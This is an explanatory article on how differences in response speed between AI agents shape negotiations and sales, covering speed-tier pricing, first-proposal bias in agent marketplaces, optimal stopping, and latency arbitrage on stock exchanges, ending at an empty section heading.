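# How differences in response speed between AI agents shape the outcomes of their interactions

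## What latency is and why agents differ in speed

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task for a person or organisation, called its principal. It reads messages, calls other software, and sends offers or instructions. Latency is the time between an event or message and the agent's completed response to it. Agents that deal with each other, or with the same third party, rarely have equal latencies. This difference, called a speed asymmetry, can determine who gets the goods and at what price, even when both agents reason equally well.

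Suppose Ana and Ben each want a refurbished laptop, and a seller has only one. Each sends a shopping agent to negotiate with the seller's sales agent. Ana's agent takes about half a minute to answer a message, and Ben's takes about five seconds. This difference hardly matters in a turn-based setting, where the world and the other agents wait until each agent has answered. The sales agent asks both for an offer, holds the laptop until both have replied, and then compares the offers. In a real-time setting, the world and the other agents carry on while an agent computes, so the laptop may be sold before Ana's agent replies.

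Researchers have mostly tested agents in turn-based settings. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROAR*, a shooting-game benchmark for agents, that most multi-agent benchmarks pause the world while a model computes. Agents therefore earn high scores on these benchmarks without any penalty for being slow.

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes ordinary tasks from latency-sensitive ones. An agent observes the world at time t, computes for a period Δ, and acts at t + Δ. In an ordinary task, its reward is R(action | context at t), so only the quality of the answer counts. In a latency-sensitive task, the reward is R(action | environment at t + Δ). For example, a $600 offer may be excellent for the listing that Ana's agent read, but worthless if the listing has since been marked "sold". Information is stale if it was true when the agent read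 it but has changed by the time the agent acts.

Throughput, unlike latency, is the amount of work a system completes per unit of time across all its users. A sales agent that handles a thousand buyers a minute has high throughput even if each buyer waits thirty seconds. Kang and colleagues cite serving software that raises throughput about 6.4 times without making answers worse, but its designers were generally not trying to shorten the wait for any particular answer.

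### Where the time goes

As a first approximation, an agent's latency is a sum:

latency = network travel + waiting for a server + reading the input + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ output speed + tool calls + human approval

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers bill by the token. Reasoning tokens are those a model generates to work out its answer before giving it. A tool call is a request to other software, such as a price lookup.

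In this example, Ana's shopping agent runs on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at standard speed. Ben's runs on the older GPT-5.6 Sol in a premium tier. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, measured Astra at 54 output tokens per second in its fastest configuration. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens per second for Sol in the premium tier. We assume that each agent needs 1,300 reasoning tokens, 200 answer tokens and one price lookup that takes a second.

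| Part of the latency | Ana's agent | Ben's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Network, waiting, reading | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Reasoning, 1,300 tokens | 24.1 s | 1.7 s |
| Answer, 200 tokens | 3.7 s | 0.3 s |
| Price lookup | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Total | about 31 s | about 5.5 s |

For both agents, the first row uses the shortest wait for a first token that Artificial Analysis reports for GPT-6 Astra, which is 2.46 seconds at low reasoning effort. This is a rough approximation, since the figure may already include a little reasoning. Ben's model generates text almost fourteen times as fast, but his agent is less than six times as fast overall because the faster tier doesn't shorten the other parts of the sum.

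The gain is even smaller for short messages. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the guide to a similar paid tier for the Claude models, describes the benefit as more output tokens per second, not a shorter time to the first token. An agent that only has to write "accepted", without reasoning first, would gain almost nothing. If Ben insists on approving every offer and takes ten minutes to look at his phone, his agent will be by far the slower one.

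The parts of an agent's latency can also overlap. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the model can keep reasoning while another program runs a tool, and a developer can instruct it to finish all the work it is already authorized to do before asking for approval. The person responds no faster, but the agent spends less time idle.

### What makes one agent slower than another

Model size is the most familiar cause of differences in speed, because a larger model does more arithmetic for every token. Storing a model's numbers at higher precision also adds work, so operators can make a model faster by rounding them. Kang and colleagues report that eight-bit numbers cut latency by up to half compared with the usual sixteen bits, with almost no loss of quality, while four-bit numbers cut it by up to three quarters but often make the answers much worse.

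Latency depends as much on the length of an agent's reasoning as on its output speed. At a fixed output speed, generating twice as many tokens takes twice as long. Developers can therefore speed up an agent without changing its hardware by lowering its reasoning effort, which in GPT-6 Astra has five levels, from low to max. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same work, as OpenAI claims for its latest two in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

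Hardware accounts for the largest differences in speed. The Ultrafast tier of GPT-5.6 Sol runs on Cerebras chips. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), Cerebras claims that users no longer have to choose between a fast model and an intelligent one, though the company is describing its own product.

The software around the model also affects latency. An agent framework adds memory, feedback and several rounds of reasoning, and each round may mean another call to the model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a basic framework raised the median latency of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. Opening new connections adds overhead too, so OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* recommends that applications with many tool calls keep one connection open across turns.

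### What speed costs in 2026

Model providers now sell speed as a separate item. *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list as of November 2026, gives prices for GPT-6.2 Astra at every speed, from deferred work to the fastest tier. The last column shows the price of one reply for which the model reads 10,000 tokens and generates 1,500, with no discount for stored input.

| Service for GPT-6.2 Astra | Price per million tokens, input / output | One reply |
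|---|---|---|
| Batch | $4 / $20 | 7 cents |
| Background, within 8 hours | $4.80 / $24 | 8.4 cents |
| Background, within 2 hours | $5.60 / $28 | 9.8 cents |
| Standard | $8 / $40 | 14 cents |
| Fast | $16 / $80 | 28 cents |
| Ultrafast, to 28 February 2027 | $24 / $120 | 42 cents |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | $48 / $240 | 84 cents |

The list gives prices but not speeds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI promises up to 2.5 times the standard speed in Fast mode, at twice the price, and up to 14 times in Ultrafast. Ultrafast's 750 tokens per second implies a standard speed of about 54, so the 1,500-token reply takes about 28 seconds at standard speed and 11 in Fast mode. At the promotional rate OpenAI offers until 30 November 2026, the reply costs 7 cents at standard speed and 14 cents in Fast mode. The extra 7 cents to save 17 seconds is negligible for somebody spending $620 on a laptop, but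 a shop whose agent sends a million such replies would pay an extra $70,000.

Customers may not always get the full "up to" speedup. *Fast mode for API Customers* says OpenAI guarantees enterprise customers more than 80 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol. At 80 tokens per second, the reply takes 19 seconds and the saving falls to nine seconds. OpenAI calculates the speed from the median request in each five-minute window, so half of the requests in a window can be slower and OpenAI will still have met its guarantee.

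Agents can also lose the extra speed their operators pay for. OpenAI may process some Fast requests at standard speed, and charge standard prices for them, when a customer sends at least a million tokens a minute and increases that traffic by more than half within fifteen minutes. A company that runs thousands of shopping agents could well meet both conditions in the minutes after a sale opens, when it most wants them to be quick.

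The premium Anthropic charges for faster responses has fallen quickly. Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 launched at up to six times the standard rate for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. It cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with the standard $5 and $25. By August 2026, fast mode for Claude Opus 5 cost only twice the standard rate, at $10 and $50 compared with the same $5 and $25, according to *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026). For the newer Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $8 and $40 in fast mode, again for up to 2.5 times the output speed. Fast mode for the stronger Fable 5.2 costs $16 and $80, according to Anthropic.

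When a provider limits a speed tier to selected customers, rivals without access cannot buy the same speed for the same model at any listed price. OpenAI opened its Ultrafast tier to a selected group of customers in August 2026, and its documentation has since been inconsistent about who may use it. OpenAI describes the tier as open to all users of GPT-6 Astra, but its FAQ is written only for organisations that have access.

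Speed is cheap, though, for a principal willing to use a weaker model. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Luna as the fastest model in the GPT-6 family, and in September 2026 it charged $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens for Luna, a hundredth of the rate for GPT-6 Astra. A principal who cares only about answering first can therefore pay less than everybody else. The premium tiers are for principals who want to answer first without using a weaker model.

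### Faster or more thorough

More computing power offers at least two advantages, because a principal can use it to get an answer sooner or to let the agent deliberate longer.

Suppose the seller's agent announces that it will choose between the offers in half a minute. Ben's agent, which generates 750 tokens per second, can either reply after five seconds or generate text for 28 seconds, as Ana's agent does. If it takes the full 28 seconds, it can produce about 21,000 tokens instead of 1,500 and send a better considered offer at the same moment as hers. In a strictly turn-based setting, replying early would gain Ben nothing, so his agent should use the extra time to deliberate. In a real-time setting, the choice depends on how quickly the situation changes and how much the extra thought improves the offer.

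Spending more only on deliberation makes an agent slower. Reasoning tokens are billed at the output rate, as Adi notes for Claude Opus 5, so a principal who raises the effort setting pays more and waits longer. Running ten copies of a model in parallel and picking the best offer costs about ten times as much without producing an offer any sooner. A richer principal may therefore have a faster agent, a more thorough one, or some mixture, and a rival can't tell which from the size of the budget.

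Anthropic's coding tool has separate controls for how fast the model runs and how much it thinks. Fast mode runs the same model at a higher speed, and the company says this doesn't change quality. The effort level controls the amount of thinking. A user who wants the quickest reply to a simple request can combine fast mode with low effort.

### From microseconds to hours

Response times in this subject range from microseconds to hours, and an hour is 3.6 billion times as long as a microsecond. Automated traders on stock exchanges compete in microseconds, or millionths of a second. A person needs roughly 250 milliseconds to react to a simple signal. Language models can be faster or slower than that. With reasoning switched off, the median latencies that Wang and colleagues measured ran from 64.5 milliseconds for a small model on a local chip to 3.2 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reasoning and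 tool calls can stretch a reply to half a minute, as they did for Ana's agent. Human approval takes minutes if the principal is holding a phone and hours if the principal is asleep.

These differences in speed affect outcomes in several ways, most of which the shopping agents can illustrate. The simplest is that a seller that takes the first acceptable offer never considers Ana's, because Ben's arrives first. Ana's agent may also bid based on an outdated price if the price changes while it is reasoning. Ben's agent can make more moves, with time for more than fifty messages in a five-minute negotiation, compared with nine for Ana's. In a group discussion, that difference would let his agent contribute far more of the conversation.

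Speed also affects which agents can react and which are committed to their last offer. An agent that matches every price change within seconds can cancel a rival's advantage almost as soon as it appears, whereas a slow one is stuck with its last offer for longer. That is usually a handicap, though in bargaining it can help to be unable to give way. If Ana and Ben were placing a joint order, Ben's quick agent would have to wait for Ana's to answer before it could complete the purchase. Speed also limits people's chance to intervene. While Ben sleeps for eight hours, his agent can complete more than 5,000 exchanges, and he can stop none of them before morning.

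## When the first reply wins the deal

Suppose Ana's shopping agent asks two shops for an offer on a refurbished laptop. The shops' sales agents offer equally good machines at the same price, but one replies in two seconds on average and the other in six. If Ana's agent tends to buy from whichever shop answers first, the faster shop will sell more laptops. How many more depends on how often it answers first and how often Ana's agent buys from the first shop to answer.

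### The arithmetic of a race

A simple model treats each reply time as random and exponentially distributed. An agent that hasn't replied yet is then as likely to do so in the next second as it was in the first. If the first shop's agent replies at an average rate of a per second and the second shop's at a rate of b, the first shop's chance of answering first is

P = ∫₀^∞ a·e^(−at) · e^(−bt) dt = a ÷ (a + b)

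In the integral, a·e^(−at) is the probability density of a reply from the first shop at time t, and e^(−bt) is the probability that the second shop has not replied by then. Mean reply times of two and six seconds correspond to rates of 1/2 and 1/6 per second, so the faster shop replies first 75% of the time.

The first shop to answer doesn't always make the sale. If the buyer takes the first offer with probability q, the faster shop's share of sales is

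share = P·q + (1 − P)·(1 − q)

When buyers choose the first offer 90% of the time (q = 90%), the faster shop makes 67.5% of sales by answering first and 2.5% after answering second, or 70% in all. If buyers were equally likely to choose either offer (q = 50%), each shop would make half the sales, whatever their speeds. The faster shop doesn't need better information than its rival, unlike a trader who snipes an outdated price.

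The exponential model gives the slower shop a relatively large share of sales because its six-second agent still replies first a quarter of the time. If both latencies hardly varied, the two-second agent would always reply first and make 90% of the sales. Real latencies have a fixed part and a variable part, so the actual split is probably between these two cases.

The slower shop has a strong incentive to catch up. If it cut its mean reply time to two seconds, its sales would rise from 30 to 50 per hundred enquiries, adding $800 in profit at $40 per laptop. Even the most expensive speed tier for GPT-6.2 Astra, at 70 cents a reply above the standard price, would add only $70 to the cost of the hundred replies. But P depends only on the ratio of the two speeds, so if the other shop then triples its own speed, the shares return to 70% and 30% while both shops pay for speed.

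### Microsoft's simulated market

The value of q for language-model buyers comes mainly from one experiment. *Magentic Marketplace* describes an open-source simulated market that Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built at Microsoft. Assistant agents buy for customers, and service agents sell for restaurants or contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, exchanges text messages with them and receives order proposals that list items and prices. It accepts a proposal by sending a payment. Each agent has to fetch its new messages, so an assistant that has one proposal can either pay or check for others.

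The customers and businesses are synthetic. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and the assistant's score for a purchase is

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. If a customer's meal costs $11 on average, its value is $22. Buying it for $9 at a suitable restaurant scores $13, while buying it at the same price from one without the required outdoor seating scores −$9. The score doesn't depend on how long the purchase takes. The researchers instruct each assistant to find the lowest price among businesses that meet all the requirements.

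Bansal and colleagues used a small market with 33 customers and 99 businesses and a medium one with 100 customers and 300 businesses. They ran each experiment five times. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with smaller open models. Newer versions have since overtaken all of them.

The researchers tested two kinds of order separately. For search position, they listed three identical businesses and varied only their order. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small Qwen3-4B chose the last position 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

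The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Buyer agents chose the first proposal 60 to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues call this tendency to accept the first proposal, regardless of what arrives later, "first-proposal bias". Microsoft's blog post *Magentic Marketplace* gives the shares for each model.

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
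|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Qwen3-14B scored zero in all three columns. It performed poorly throughout the study and often stopped before paying for anything.

### How large the advantage is

Bansal and colleagues summarise the result as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. In the table, assistants chose the first proposal 14 times as often as the third with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13 times as often with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12 times as often with GPT-OSS-20B. The ratio was only 4.5 for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where assistants chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. In a talk on *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal put the share accepting the first proposal at "almost 80 to 100%",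 a range that excludes GPT-4.1's 60%.

The sample also seems to have been small. Every share in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about fifteen choices per model, far fewer than in the 100-customer market. The largest finite ratio that fifteen choices can produce is 14 to 1, so a thirtyfold advantage would need a larger or pooled sample. The evidence for the bias itself is stronger. If an agent picked at random among three proposals, the chance of it choosing the first at least nine times in fifteen, as GPT-4.1 apparently did, would be about 3%. The chance of it doing so at least fourteen times, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did, would be a few in a million.

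Comparing the first reply with the third also makes speed look more valuable than it would be to most businesses. A restaurant that always answers third and then becomes the fastest might multiply its sales by 14. But a restaurant that already answers first a third of the time, like each of its two rivals, can at most triple its sales.

Bansal and colleagues recorded the order in which proposals arrived but describe no controlled delays, so their test doesn't show how the advantage of replying first depends on the length of the lead. A lead of a tenth of a second might have a quite different effect from a lead of a minute. If all three proposals are there when the assistant next checks its messages, it can compare them without waiting any longer.

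The test also doesn't compare speed with quality. The researchers say the businesses were identical in the search-position test, but they don't say so for the proposal test, and they don't describe deliberately sending a better offer late. Their warning that assistants would exclude better proposals that arrive late is therefore an inference. If the three offers were equally good, the assistants lost nothing by taking the first.

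Other results from the same market suggest that the assistants didn't ignore price. When search returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total utility. They beat a baseline that chose at random among businesses meeting every requirement, which would have been hard to do without finding lower prices. The assistants may have compared prices in text messages before any business sent a formal proposal. If an assistant then asked its favourite for a proposal first, a high acceptance rate for first proposals would partly reflect a choice the assistant had already made.

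Some evidence suggests that the bias hurts customers when offers differ. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to a hundred, total utility in the medium restaurant market fell by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 4.3% for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that longer lists led assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early proposals. But longer lists also give a model more text to keep track of, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

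### Anchoring or stopping early

Bansal and colleagues describe the bias both as anchoring and as settling for the first acceptable offer, but these are different mechanisms. A buyer that settles for the first acceptable offer never considers later ones. An anchored buyer does consider them, but judges them by the first. If Ana's agent first sees a laptop at $690, a second at $660 may look like a bargain even though $620 is a common price.

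To test whether an agent favors the first offer because it stops at the first acceptable one or because it is anchored, an experimenter could hold back all the offers and show them together. An agent that stops early would no longer favor the fastest reply, but an anchored agent might still give too much weight to whichever offer it read first. The experimenter could also make the first offer unacceptable. An agent that stops early should then judge the second offer on its merits, while an anchored agent's view of it would depend on how bad the first had been.

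The existing evidence better supports the explanation that agents stop early. The stronger models showed little bias toward the first business in a list, so they don't simply prefer whatever comes first. The Microsoft post also describes the agents as accepting a proposal without waiting for others or comparing them systematically. However, the list contained business names rather than priced offers, and the published tests included neither of the two experiments above.

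### When taking the first offer makes sense

Stopping early can be the right decision. The classical theory of search, which the economist Martin Weitzman set out in 1979, concerns a buyer who pays a fixed cost for each new offer and can always return to an earlier one. *BEACON* (2025), a paper on when to stop sampling answers from a language model, explains that the best policy is to accept any offer that reaches a threshold called the reservation price. At that threshold, the expected gain from one more offer equals its cost.

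Suppose shops' prices for Ana's laptop are spread evenly between $600 and $700. If her best offer so far is p, one more offer saves her (p − 600)² ÷ 200 dollars on average. If each new offer costs her $2 in waiting and computing, the average saving equals that cost at p = $620. Her agent should therefore accept only offers up to $620, which means accepting the first offer 20% of the time. An agent that accepts the first offer 90% of the time must be accepting prices up to $690. That would make sense only if another offer cost Ana $40.50, which is implausible when a reply takes seconds and costs cents.

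Agents should be choosier when offers arrive faster. *PROSE* (2026), a paper on machine-learning systems that exchange information when they happen to be connected, proves that when offers arrive at random times, the threshold for accepting one rises with the arrival rate and falls with the cost of delay. If the $2 in Ana's example is the cost of waiting half a minute for the next offer, waiting for each offer would cost her only 33 cents if they came every five seconds, and her agent should hold out for about $608.

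But an agent has more reason to accept early when offers can expire. Suppose Ana's agent has an offer of $630 and can wait for one more at no cost. If the first offer is certain to stay open, waiting saves $4.50 on average, for an expected price of $625.50. If there is a 20% chance that the first offer will expire, the agent will sometimes have to take the new one, whose average price is $650. The expected price after waiting is then 0.8 × $625.50 + 0.2 × $650 = $630.40, so the agent should accept the $630 offer immediately.

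Neither reason to hurry applies in Magentic Marketplace, where the score doesn't depend on time and proposals list items and prices but no expiry date. Taking the first offer there makes sense mainly if the assistant has good reason to think the others will be no better.

### Newer models

Tests published in 2026 show that most newer models competently compare offers shown side by side. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models 3,600 choices between hotels in New York, in sets of two or three. Each choice appeared in its original order and with the options swapped. Kireyev treats consistency across the two orders as a test that a model must pass before its preferences mean anything, because if a model always books the first hotel, its choices can't be used to measure how it values price or quality.

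The test relies on a simple property of swapped lists. A model that cares only about the hotels picks the same one of a pair both times, and that hotel is first in exactly one of the two lists. Its rate of choosing the first-listed hotel is therefore 50%, while a model that follows position alone scores 0% or 100%. Kireyev fails any model outside the range from 15% to 85%. For the pairs, the analysis then fits

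Pr(choose A) = σ(c + price effect + quality effects)

where σ converts any number into a probability, the effects depend on the differences between the two hotels, and c is the pull of the first position. If the hotels are identical and c is 2, the model books the first one 88% of the time.

Five models failed, with rates from 88.2% to 100%, all of them small open models such as Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. The other 23 passed, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, though some still favoured earlier or later options. Mistral-Nemo 12B chose the first-listed hotel 80.7% of the time, while the Qwen3 models that passed chose it near 20% of the time, favouring later options.

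Kireyev presents this as a check for the effect that Bansal and colleagues found, but the order in which options are listed differs from the order in which replies arrive. Both hotels are already on the page when the model chooses, so it can't stop after seeing only one. A model could easily pass PriceBench and still buy from the first shop to reply. Kireyev notes that agents working over several turns with tools remain untested.

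Listing order still matters in some settings. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of how sellers' marketing cues affect AI shoppers, found a strong bias toward earlier options and warns that any test based on choices must control for it. *Toolflation* (2026), whose buyers run on the more recent Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also tracks how often they choose the first option listed, but not how often they choose the first to answer.

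First offers can affect the terms of a deal as well as who gets it. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) placed 11 buyers and 11 sellers in a double auction, a market where both sides post prices and a trade happens when a buyer's price meets a seller's. The researchers gave each agent a reservation price, the most it could pay or the least it could accept. They ran the market ten times for each of three models.

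Agents on the side that posted first tried for a wide range of profits. In the markets run by GPT-5.4, agents on the other side then opened at exactly their own reservation prices in all but one case, offering to trade for no profit. A buyer that could pay up to $2.50 would open with a bid of $2.50, although it could have started lower and raised its bid later. Struski and colleagues call this anchoring, though an anchored agent would normally move toward the other side's number rather than to its own limit. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the pattern was partly reversed, and in some runs the side that posted first gave up its profit.

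Speed played no part in these results, because the researchers picked at random which agent could act next. The results do show what an agent might gain by posting first, which a faster agent could do more often in a real-time market. They also show that a newer model won't necessarily take the first deal available. GPT-5.4's agents mostly improved their prices a cent at a time and waited until the gap between the two sides' prices had almost closed. They averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round, when the efficient number was six. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents settled more readily, accepting prices about 50 cents away from their own side's best offer.

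Negotiations between a single buyer and seller provide more conventional evidence of anchoring. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), GPT and Gemini models haggled over a camera and generally agreed on a higher price when the seller opened at $550 than at $520. The average price was lower still when the buyer made the first offer. In the double auction, by contrast, the side that opened didn't always benefit.

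Training may reduce early stopping. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller agent facing three buyers whose opening bids all fell between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent pursued the buyer who had bid $10.50 and never approached the other two, one of whom had a budget of $40.11. After training, it used its first three turns to quote its list price of $34.99 to each buyer and see how they responded. This is a single illustrative case, and the untrained agent chose the highest opening bid, not the earliest, but it made the same mistake of committing before it learned what the others would pay.

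None of these 2026 experiments replicates the original test of proposal order. A proper replication would send identical offers with randomly assigned delays, then lower the slower offer's price until the buyer switched. *A Cue's Hidden Price* already measures marketing cues by the price premium each can offset. A head start could be measured similarly, by the discount a shop replying in six seconds would need to offer to sell as many laptops as one replying in two.

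## How faster traders profit from slower ones

A shop whose agent replies first wins a sale that its rival might otherwise have made. On a stock exchange, a fast trader can also take money directly from a slower one by accepting an offer before the slower trader can withdraw it.

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, listing the prices at which traders offer to buy or sell it. Each offer is a quote, and anyone can accept it until its owner cancels it. Traders who post quotes for a living are market makers. Suppose a share is worth $100, and a market maker offers to buy it for $99.90 and to sell it for $100.10. The gap between the two prices is the spread. The market maker earns half the spread, 10 cents, when an ordinary investor accepts either quote. Investors pay this half-spread to trade immediately.

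### One snipe, step by step

Suppose the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, and a share that moves with the index is suddenly worth $101. A market maker's offer to sell the share at $100.10 is now 90 cents too cheap, so the market maker's program sends the exchange a cancellation. At almost the same moment, the programs of nine rival firms respond to the same jump by sending orders to buy at $100.10.

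The exchange processes messages about each stock one at a time, in order of arrival. If it processes the cancellation first, the nine buy orders expire unfilled. If it processes a buy order first, the firm that sent it pays $100.10 for a share worth $101, and the exchange tells the market maker that its cancellation came too late. The other eight firms get nothing. The winning firm has sniped the quote and made 90 cents from latency arbitrage.

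None of the firms needed secret information, because they all saw the jump in Chicago. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes the profit to the design of the exchange. Even if ten firms react at the same instant with identical equipment, an exchange that handles one message at a time must put one of them first.

### How sniping widens the spread

Market makers have to recover these losses from ordinary investors. In the model of Budish and colleagues, N equally fast firms can either quote or snipe. Investors trade an average of λ times per minute and pay the half-spread h each time. The share's value jumps an average of μ times per minute. L(h) is the expected amount by which a jump exceeds h, counting smaller jumps as zero because they aren't worth sniping.

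When a large enough jump occurs, the market maker has one chance in N of cancelling in time, and each sniper has one chance in N of winning. Their profits per minute are therefore

market maker: λ·h − μ·L(h)·(N − 1) ÷ N

sniper: μ·L(h) ÷ N

If quoting paid better than sniping, a sniper would start quoting at a slightly narrower spread. If it paid worse, the market maker would give up quoting and snipe instead. In equilibrium the two profits must be equal, which gives

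λ·h = μ·L(h)

Suppose investors make nine trades a minute and the share's value jumps by $1 once a minute. Then 9h = 1 − h, so the half-spread h is 10 cents, as in the example above. Investors pay the market maker 90 cents a minute. With ten firms, the market maker loses nine races in ten and 90 cents each time. That averages 81 cents a minute, which leaves it 9 cents. Each sniper wins a tenth of the races, so it also makes 9 cents a minute on average.

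A market maker too slow to compete can still quote at this spread. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) extends the model to slow firms. Snipers always hit these firms' outdated quotes. In the example, a slow firm collects 90 cents a minute from investors and loses 90 cents to snipers, so it breaks even.

### Why getting faster doesn't end the race

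The equation for the spread includes neither the firms' speed nor their number. If all ten firms halve their latency, each still wins a tenth of the races, and investors still pay 10 cents per trade. But a sniper that upgraded alone could win every race and make 90 cents a minute instead of 9, while one that fell behind would make nothing. Each firm therefore has a reason to buy speed, even though the group gains nothing from it.

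If staying competitive costs each firm 9 cents a minute, the ten firms together spend the whole 90 cents that investors pay. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, also concludes in a summary of the model that competition erodes the firms' net profits and that investors ultimately bear the cost of speed.

Budish and colleagues studied opportunities to profit from price differences between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit per opportunity hardly changed. They estimated that this trade was worth about $75 million a year.

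Evidence from Sweden also suggests that relative speed matters. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2019) found that faster high-frequency trading firms earned significantly more than slower ones, and that firms did better after an equipment upgrade moved them up the speed ranking. However, Aquilina and colleagues point out that the study doesn't separate sniping profits from the firms' other trading profits.

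### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Races are hard to see in ordinary market data because a firm's failed attempt to trade at an outdated quote doesn't change the order book. Aquilina and colleagues instead obtained the messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other, including the exchange's replies to failed orders and cancellations. The data included about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015, covering the 350 largest listed companies in the UK.

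The researchers counted a set of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- At least one of them tried to trade. The others could be trying to trade or to cancel.
- At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first.

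To apply the last condition, they set the longest allowed gap by adding the time the exchange took to process the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, to the fastest reaction they observed from any trader, 29 microseconds. They capped the gap at 500 microseconds.

"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found 537 races a day between traders, or about one a minute, for the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies. The winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds on average, and most commonly by only 5 to 10. In about 4% of races, the first loser's message had reached the exchange slightly earlier, but random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

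The races for an average FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the value traded. Coincidence can't explain this clustering. If relevant messages had arrived at random at their average rate, two would have arrived within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They also lost most often, as the model predicts for firms of similar speed. In about 90% of races, the winner traded against an outdated quote rather than cancelling one. The top six did about 80% of this trading, known as sniping, but had posted 42% of the quotes that were hit. Four of the six specialised in sniping and took about five times as much liquidity as they provided.

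Slower firms seldom tried to cancel their outdated quotes. Firms outside the top six attempted to cancel during a race less than 8% of the time, compared with 35% for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues guess that by the time a slower firm realises its quote is outdated, the exchange has already notified it of the trade.

The method detects races between firms of similar speed, but it may miss those in which one firm is much faster. Slower firms that can see they are too late may send nothing, which leaves no failed message to count.

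### What the races cost investors

The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races showed a loss for the winner one second later. But races were so frequent that the profits added up to 0.42 basis points (0.0042%) of all trading, or about 42 pence per £10,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that households saving for retirement needn't worry about this amount, but that large investors should care.

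The effect on the spread is more noticeable. The researchers estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of trading immediately by 17%. They calculated this by dividing race profits, 0.53 basis points, by the spreads investors paid outside races, roughly 3.2 basis points. The spread wouldn't disappear, because market makers also lose money to traders with private information. In the earlier example, if half of the jumps reflected private information, ending sniping would reduce the half-spread from 10 cents to about 5.3 cents.

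The estimated saving for investors depends heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. It falls to 7% with a window of 50 microseconds and rises to 42% with one of 3 milliseconds, though in the longer window some later messages may be reactions to earlier ones. The estimate also assumes that competing market makers would pass their savings on to investors.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $4.8 billion was at stake in the world's stock markets in 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. To get this figure, they applied a rate from one exchange in 2015 to markets with different rules and geography. The estimate excludes bonds, currencies, futures and options.

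Most of these figures measure a transfer from one trader to another, so they don't show whether traders are worse off overall. Wah and Wellman (2013) used a simulation to study that question in *Latency Arbitrage, Market Fragmentation, and Efficiency*. In the simulation, a single stock traded on two exchanges, and ordinary traders learned the best price across both only after a delay. An infinitely fast arbitrageur watched both exchanges and traded whenever a buyer on one offered more than a seller on the other asked.

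In Wah and Wellman's model, splitting trade between two exchanges and adding the arbitrageur reduced the total gains from trade. One possible reason is that an immediate match isn't always the best one. Suppose a seller wants at least $99. One buyer will pay $100, and a moment later another will pay $104. If the seller can trade only once, selling to the first buyer creates a gain of $1, while selling to the second creates a gain of $5. Total gains rose when Wah and Wellman replaced continuous trading with periodic auctions. But the ordinary traders in their model followed simple random rules, whereas real traders might change their prices or switch exchanges if they kept losing to an arbitrageur.

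### When fast traders help

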